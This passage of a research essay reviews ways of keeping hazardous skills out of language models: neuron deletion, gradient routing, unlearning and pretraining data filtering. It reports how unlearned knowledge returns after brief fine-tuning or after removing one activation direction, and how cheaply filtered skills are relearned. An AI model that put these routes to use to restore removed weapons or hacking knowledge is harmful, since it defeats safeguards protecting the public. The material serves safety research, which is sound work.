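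If the model's loss is about 2 nats, a 2.9 per cent rise is 0.058 nats, about 22 times the earlier estimate for losing the hundredth most common quantum. The deletion could have destroyed about twenty skills that common, or a much larger number of rarer ones.

The figure also comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, with the allowed rise in loss fixed at 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in absolute terms. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the largest model used about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Other researchers doubt the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than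 a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' workings.

Even if Cammarata is right, readable neurons would not be removable skills. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, but that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its function is clear, but deleting it to weaken the model's hacking knowledge would also weaken its knowledge of the Bible.

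I think the autumn's results make it much easier to trace which neurons a skill uses, but they do not change how much skills overlap.

### Choosing the location before training

A developer can also choose in advance where in the network a skill will develop. Cloud and colleagues introduced a method for this, gradient routing, in 2024. Each training example has a label, and on examples of the target skill a mask blocks parts of the gradient so that the skill develops in a chosen region. After training, the developer deletes that region. The method tolerates some imperfect labelling because, once the region has the skill, unlabelled examples of it produce little loss and therefore little gradient to build a second copy elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues called this absorption.

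Their masks still let examples of the target skill update some weights outside the region, namely the ones through which feed-forward layers write their output. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a stricter variant, SGTM, by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of biology knowledge, the model kept more of its general knowledge, and more of its knowledge close to biology, than with the 2024 method. The 2024 method matched the trade-off of a weak data filter but needed more computation.

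*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several skills in one model. A large core holds general knowledge, and small auxiliary modules each hold one labelled capability. The operator switches on only the modules that a given user is allowed to use. One such model approximates five separate models trained on filtered data. Its designers can also let a module's training text update the core some of the time, which makes the model better at that capability but means that switching off the module removes less of it.

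One would expect that trade-off if capabilities consist of shared and private quanta. In the two-part parity tasks, for example, routing one task's samples into a module would put only that task's private bit there. The core would learn the shared parity from the seven other tasks that use it, so after deletion the loss on the routed task should return only to half a bit. Routing can confine a quantum to a module only if the network learns it mainly from the labelled examples.

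Gradient routing has also been applied to reinforcement learning, where training can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adds two small sets of weights to the model, one for behaviour to keep and one for behaviour to remove. When a detector flags an episode, only the second set is updated, at double strength to keep the overall training pressure the same. Switching that set off after training should remove the behaviour. The skill to be removed is whatever the detector flags, which is easier to specify than a subject such as biology.

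### Whether unlearned skills come back

The usual way to remove a skill from a model trained in the ordinary way is unlearning, further training meant to suppress one body of knowledge while preserving the rest. Many tests of unlearning use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Unlearned models can score close to chance on WMDP, but most of their scores later rise again.

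*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a model unlearned with a method called RMU that recovered most of its hazardous capabilities after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 training steps of eight examples each restored nearly all of the performance on the biology questions, and no method in the comparison withstood this. For the older methods, training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough. The paper's own method, K-FADE, resisted Wikipedia text best but failed under training on related documents. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports that harmless fine-tuning can reverse unlearning, which matters because users of open models often fine-tune them without intending to undo anything.

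Newer methods are better at making a model forget, but the forgetting isn't much more durable. On a test that asks a model to forget facts about invented authors, *BLADE* (2026) reports scores of 0.97 for its own method, 0.83 for PDU and 0.64 or less for six others. One pass over the forgotten material degraded the results of the top two methods. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that leaves a model slower to recover the material than older methods do, though it still falls short of a model retrained without that material.

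Retraining is the right comparison, because fast relearning alone doesn't prove that a skill was still there. The chess models that had never trained on replies to check also learned them with little training, since they already had everything the skill builds on. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found a better test. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then asked about other deleted facts that nobody could infer from the first ones. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning couldn't have taught those facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

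Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside the models and similarly concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the researchers compared the probabilities that 23 unlearned models gave to the text of each answer, instead of asking the models to choose a letter. In 14 of the models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the cybersecurity questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

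The methods hid the answers in two ways. Some installed something like a trigger, so that text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's computation. These methods tended to look best on the ordinary test. Others let the answer form in the middle layers, then lowered its rank near the output. K-FADE and another method, CUT, seemed at first to do better, since their models ranked the right answer first only 32 to 47 per cent of the time. Removing a single direction from the models' activations raised that to between 72 and 84 per cent. In a few models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons restored some of the suppressed answers to first place.

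In terms of the quantization model, these methods seem to leave the old quanta in place and teach one more, which spoils the answer on certain text. That would explain why so little retraining undoes them, since it only has to remove the newest quantum. The survey gives a similar explanation in geometric terms. NPO, a common unlearning method, leaves the model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights are enough to reverse the unlearning.

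Fine-tuning can bring back a removed skill. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* points out that a provider that keeps its weights private and lets customers fine-tune a model through its own service can reapply the same unlearning update afterwards with little computation. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, and the provider can't make them reapply the update.

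## Keeping a skill out by filtering the training data

Unlearning often hides a skill without removing it. An alternative is to filter the relevant text out of the training data, so that the network never learns the skill. Under the quantization model, this works if the number of examples that get past the filter stays below the data threshold $\tau$. The theory also predicts how a filter affects neighbouring skills, how long it delays learning of the target skill, and how easily that skill comes back. Since August 2025, several groups have published filtering experiments that bear on these predictions. None set out to test the theory, so the comparisons with it are new, as is any calculation below without a named source.

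### Documents, tokens and quanta

A filter removes documents or tokens, not individual quanta. Predicting the text of a medical article uses quanta for grammar, interpreting statistics and general biology as well as for medicine, so deleting the article lowers the use frequency of all of them. The remaining data still has plenty of examples for learning grammar, but it may have too few for learning a rarer quantum that medicine shares with biology.

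Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 10,000 of them medical, and a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a quantum. One medical quantum helps on 2,000 tokens in the medical documents and 1,200 in news stories and novels. One biology quantum helps on 600 tokens in the medical documents and 900 elsewhere. A document filter removes every medical document. A token filter removes 90 per cent of the tokens that use the medical quantum throughout the corpus, and wrongly removes 10 per cent of those that use the biology quantum. The table shows how many examples remain.

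| Quantum | No filter | Document filter | Token filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 3,200 | 1,200 | 320 |
| Biology | 1,500 | 900 | 1,350 |

After the document filter, the network still learns the medical quantum but not the biology one, the opposite of what the developer wanted. With the token filter, it learns the biology quantum and not the medical one. These numbers are invented for illustration, but the problem is general. A stricter document filter would catch the news stories too, but would also remove more biology.

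Filtering whole documents is a coarse way to remove a skill. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the weak filter for removing biology from Wikipedia deleted only the articles classified as biology, while the strict filter also deleted everything on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Document filters can also miss relevant text inside the documents they keep. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* recounts that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

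That paper compares filtering tokens with filtering whole documents. Its researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and tried to remove medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. A small classifier labelled every token. The researchers then either ignored the loss on medical tokens during training (masking) or also replaced those tokens with a blank marker so that the model never read them (removal). For models of 521 million parameters, they varied the strictness of the filters to remove between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology text than models trained with document filtering.

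The advantage of filtering tokens is less obvious in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which repeated the medical experiment with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The document filter removed 20 per cent of the corpus, and the token filter removed 15 per cent (20 per cent for the largest model). The token filter raised the loss on medical questions about twice as much as the document filter did, but it also raised the loss on biology questions about twice as much. With either filter, the rise for biology was 24 to 35 per cent of the rise for medicine. These results don't refute the first study, because a fair comparison needs equal medical loss, as in that study, but they do show that filtering tokens still raises the loss on a related subject.

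Tokens don't correspond to quanta either, because a classifier finds tokens that are about medicine, while the developer wants to remove the tokens that teach it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* acknowledges that some influential tokens contain no medical knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had a related problem at Anthropic when they filtered out text that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. They tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. When they added the best-scoring classifier to their filter as a second step, the trained model did slightly better on questions about the hazardous subject than a model trained without a filter. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

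### Whether neighbouring abilities survive

If the target skill relies on quanta that other skills don't use, losing them should hardly affect anything else, and any damage should fall on the subjects closest to that skill. The experiments mostly support this prediction.

In the largest filtering experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their strong filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a final phase with more specialised text. They tested for this knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, which is also used to test unlearning. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original questions, so they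 dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the model never saw the options side by side, and the researchers compared the probability it gave each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

The other studies of language models also found small side effects:

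- In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing gives 25 per cent. They found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. When they made the filter too aggressive, chemistry and biology suffered most.
- In the medical experiment, the 1.8-billion-parameter models with filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change, and only the token filter slightly reduced biology.

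Anthropic's result fits the theory least well. The model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing, whereas a network that lacks the relevant quanta should have none. The filter may have let too much through, or the remaining advantage may come from test-taking tricks like choosing the longest answer.

The cleanest separation comes from protein models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models to predict missing parts of protein sequences and filtered viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins by about 0.4 nats at 650 million parameters, and changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008 at every size. When the filter covered only some groups of viruses, the damage was largely limited to the families it removed, as one would expect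 if each family has private quanta. In the largest model, a single family accounted for about 78 per cent of the damage, and this was the family that the unfiltered model predicted best. This fits the theory, because a filter can only take away quanta that the model would otherwise have learned.

The medical researchers trained linear probes on their filtered models and found that the models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model could, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Ordinary text seems to be enough to teach a model what medicine looks like, and the filter seems to remove the finer distinctions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that switching off a subject's module raises the loss mainly on a sparse set of subject-specific tokens, which is the pattern a few private quanta would produce.

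Average scores could still hide the loss of a few neighbouring quanta. O'Brien and colleagues caution that deleting so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question how filtering one domain affects abilities in another, along with closely entangled skills such as attacking and defending computer systems.

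### Whether the delay grows with scale

If a filter lets through a fixed fraction $f$ of a skill's examples, a model should need $1/f$ times as much training data to learn the skill, whatever the scale. But the measured delays grow with scale.

In the medical experiment, the researchers asked how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. The factor rose with model size for both kinds of filter, and at 1.8 billion parameters it was about 30 for filtering documents and over 7,000 for removing tokens. The equivalent reduction in data is much smaller, about 5.5-fold for documents and 84-fold for tokens. It is roughly the square root of the reduction in computation, because the researchers gave larger models proportionally more text and computation grows as the product of parameters and training tokens. The 7,000 figure also probably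 relies on extrapolation, since the smallest model in the series needed only about 870 times less computation than the largest.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters trained without certain specialised subjects. The paper speculates that a small model makes most of its progress on any subject by learning general language structure, which other text provides just as well, while a larger model also learns things specific to the subject, which the filtered data lacks.

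The quantization model can accommodate this explanation only by dropping the assumption that a subject's text uses a single quantum. The filter then delays the learning of private quanta but not of shared ones. At small scale, nearly everything the model learns about the subject is shared, so the filtered model hardly lags. In the chess experiments, the relative contribution $s$ of other data also shrank during training. By the formula for the effective fraction, this would raise the delay from a filter with $f = 0.01$ from about 7-fold to about 40-fold. If $s$ kept shrinking, the delay would approach but never exceed $1/f = 100$.

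The token filter seems to have exceeded the $1/f$ limit. Its classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. If it also missed about 11 per cent of the medical tokens, $1/f$ is only about 9, far below the estimated 84. Part of the gap may come from using loss as the measure, because a model that is never trained to produce the filtered tokens will give medical words a low probability even where it has some idea of the answer. The researchers concede that this favours their method.

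Dependence between quanta could explain the rest. If medical quanta build on one another, the filter delays the parents, and their children then need more examples than usual from a corpus that contains fewer. These effects multiply, so a child that needs nine times as many examples without its parent would be learned about 80 times later in a corpus with a ninth of the examples. In that case, the assumption that fails is that quanta are independent. Nobody has run an experiment that separates the two explanations.

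The researchers tested the effect of $f$ by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. The delay in computation fell as a power law in the error rate. Like a delay of $1/f$, it fell steeply at low error rates, where even a small increase made the filter much less effective, and changed little at high error rates.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* contains a more direct test of a leaky filter. The researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, and the filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, so $f$ was 0.5. If only the subject's own examples taught the subject, the filtered model should have done as well on it as an unfiltered model halfway through training. It instead matched one 85 per cent of the way through. In the formula for the effective fraction, this gives an $s$ of about 2.3, so the other text did more than twice as much to lower the loss on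 the subject as the subject's own examples. The chess models got far less help from other data, presumably because replying to a check is a narrower skill than predicting a whole scientific paper. The $1/f$ rule is therefore a poor guide to the loss on a subject's text, but it might still be a good guide to the private quanta within it.

Maiwald and colleagues trained every protein model on 315 billion tokens, so only capacity grew from the smallest, with 8 million parameters, to the largest, with 3 billion. On a test of how mutations affect viral proteins, the rank correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for the filtered models. On other proteins, the two kinds of model improved equally. In the theory, extra capacity lets the unfiltered models learn viral quanta further down the list, while the filtered models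 have no examples to learn them from. The filtered models still improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones, so they must learn some of what this test requires from other proteins.

Larger filtered models are still better at the missing subject than smaller ones in absolute terms, according to the researchers' own summary of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They only fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size. If $f$ stays fixed, the theory predicts that this trend will eventually reverse, once the training set is so large that more than $\tau$ examples get past the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the same possibility and calls for tests on models of more than 7 billion parameters. The scaling studies stop at 5 billion, and O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, so nobody has observed the reversal, and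 current evidence can't rule it out.

### How quickly the skill comes back

As in the chess models, filtering out a specialised subject leaves the prerequisites of the missing skill in place, so the filtered model should learn the skill from much less data than a new model would need. Learning it should still take longer than recovering an unlearned skill, because the filtered model has to learn the quanta themselves.

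The results of O'Brien and colleagues support the second prediction. They trained their models further on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the withheld subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best available safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, because they had never learned it. Even so, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of the text used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good data, since the WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost more than 200,000 dollars to make.

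In the medical experiments, by contrast, the skill seemed to return almost at once. Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical research papers a model needed before its loss on such papers matched that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression |
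|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, while the largest unfiltered model had read around 4 billion tokens of the text that the filter removed. A filtered model can hardly have made up that difference with so little text, even with every prerequisite in place. The target was probably too easy to reach. The unfiltered model had no extra training on research papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* avoids this problem by including general scientific papers in the text that every model sees. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked the loss on medical questions during this training, which is a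 better measure of medical knowledge. On that measure, the model with suppression was still behind the one with filtered documents at the end.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method, suppression, trains the model once every 50 steps to get worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. Two models of the same size both lacked the medical skill, yet one needed 20 times as much text as the other to reach the same loss. This is hard to describe in the quantization model, where a network has either learned a quantum or not. The basic theory can't account for the difference because it uses a single threshold $\tau$ for every quantum, but the $\kappa/p$ rule can, since suppression could raise the conditional complexity $\kappa$ of the missing quanta by moving the network further from them.

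The timing of suppression also affects how selective it is. In the 521-million-parameter model, regaining the skill took 16 times as many tokens as with filtering alone when suppression started 60 per cent of the way through training, and 13.5 times as many when it started at the beginning. But the late start raised the loss on biology questions by 1.02, compared with 0.70 for the early start. In smaller models a late start had a clearer advantage. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training the features behind medical predictions are not yet distinct from those behind other abilities, and that larger models separate them sooner.

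The protein models fit the prediction of fast relearning best. Every filtered model regained the lost performance on viral sequences within 1.4 billion tokens, which cost under 80 dollars in computing for the largest model. The unfiltered models had trained on roughly 15 billion viral tokens, assuming viral sequences are of average length, so relearning took less than a tenth as much data as learning the first time. Relearning slightly raised the loss on other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the increase was 0.011 to 0.026 nats, a larger change than the filter itself had caused.

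Larger medical models needed less further training to relearn the skill, as a share of pretraining, but larger protein models needed more. Maiwald and colleagues kept the pretraining budget fixed, while the larger medical models were trained on more text. The larger protein models learned faster per step but had a larger gap to close. The theory predicts this larger gap, because a larger unfiltered model has learned more private quanta, which the filtered model must then learn.

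In the medical filtering experiments, recovering the skill in the 1.8-billion-parameter models took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU unlearning. It took 3 times as many as after RMU when training had only ignored the loss on medical tokens, and 13 times as many when training had replaced those tokens. A model that reads medical words without having to predict them apparently still learns something about them. Removing the text from the input as well is therefore a better way to keep a skill out for good.

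### Supplying or inferring the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a user can supply missing knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so they mostly lacked facts. Models learn to read a passage and reason about it from every kind of text, so a filter aimed at one subject leaves those skills intact.

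Safeguards added after pretraining can cover this gap. When O'Brien and colleagues used a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of the withheld subject, the filtered models also failed the questions that came with the abstract. Further training combined with supplied text still defeated every defence they tried. A laboratory that keeps its weights private can also leave the skill in and restrict access to it. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model for approved organisations. Refusals and classifiers, as Anthropic says, guard against dangerous outputs without changing what the model knows.

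The protein experiments suggest that a model can partly work out the missing knowledge from the data that remains. Maiwald and colleagues further trained a filtered model of 3 billion parameters on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before any such training. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33 per cent of the gap. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still scored 0.091 higher on the first set of tests, so the allowed data did not fully replace the missing data. Judging the effect of a mutation seems to combine principles that hold for all proteins with details of particular families, and only the details must be learned from the family itself.

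Some behaviours may not depend on any skill that filtering could remove separately. Earlier studies filtered toxic text out of pretraining and sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that they did not consistently resist further harmful training more than unfiltered models did. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In the quantization model's terms, a model needs few quanta specific to rudeness, because it learns the words, the grammar and the sense of what hurts people from ordinary text.
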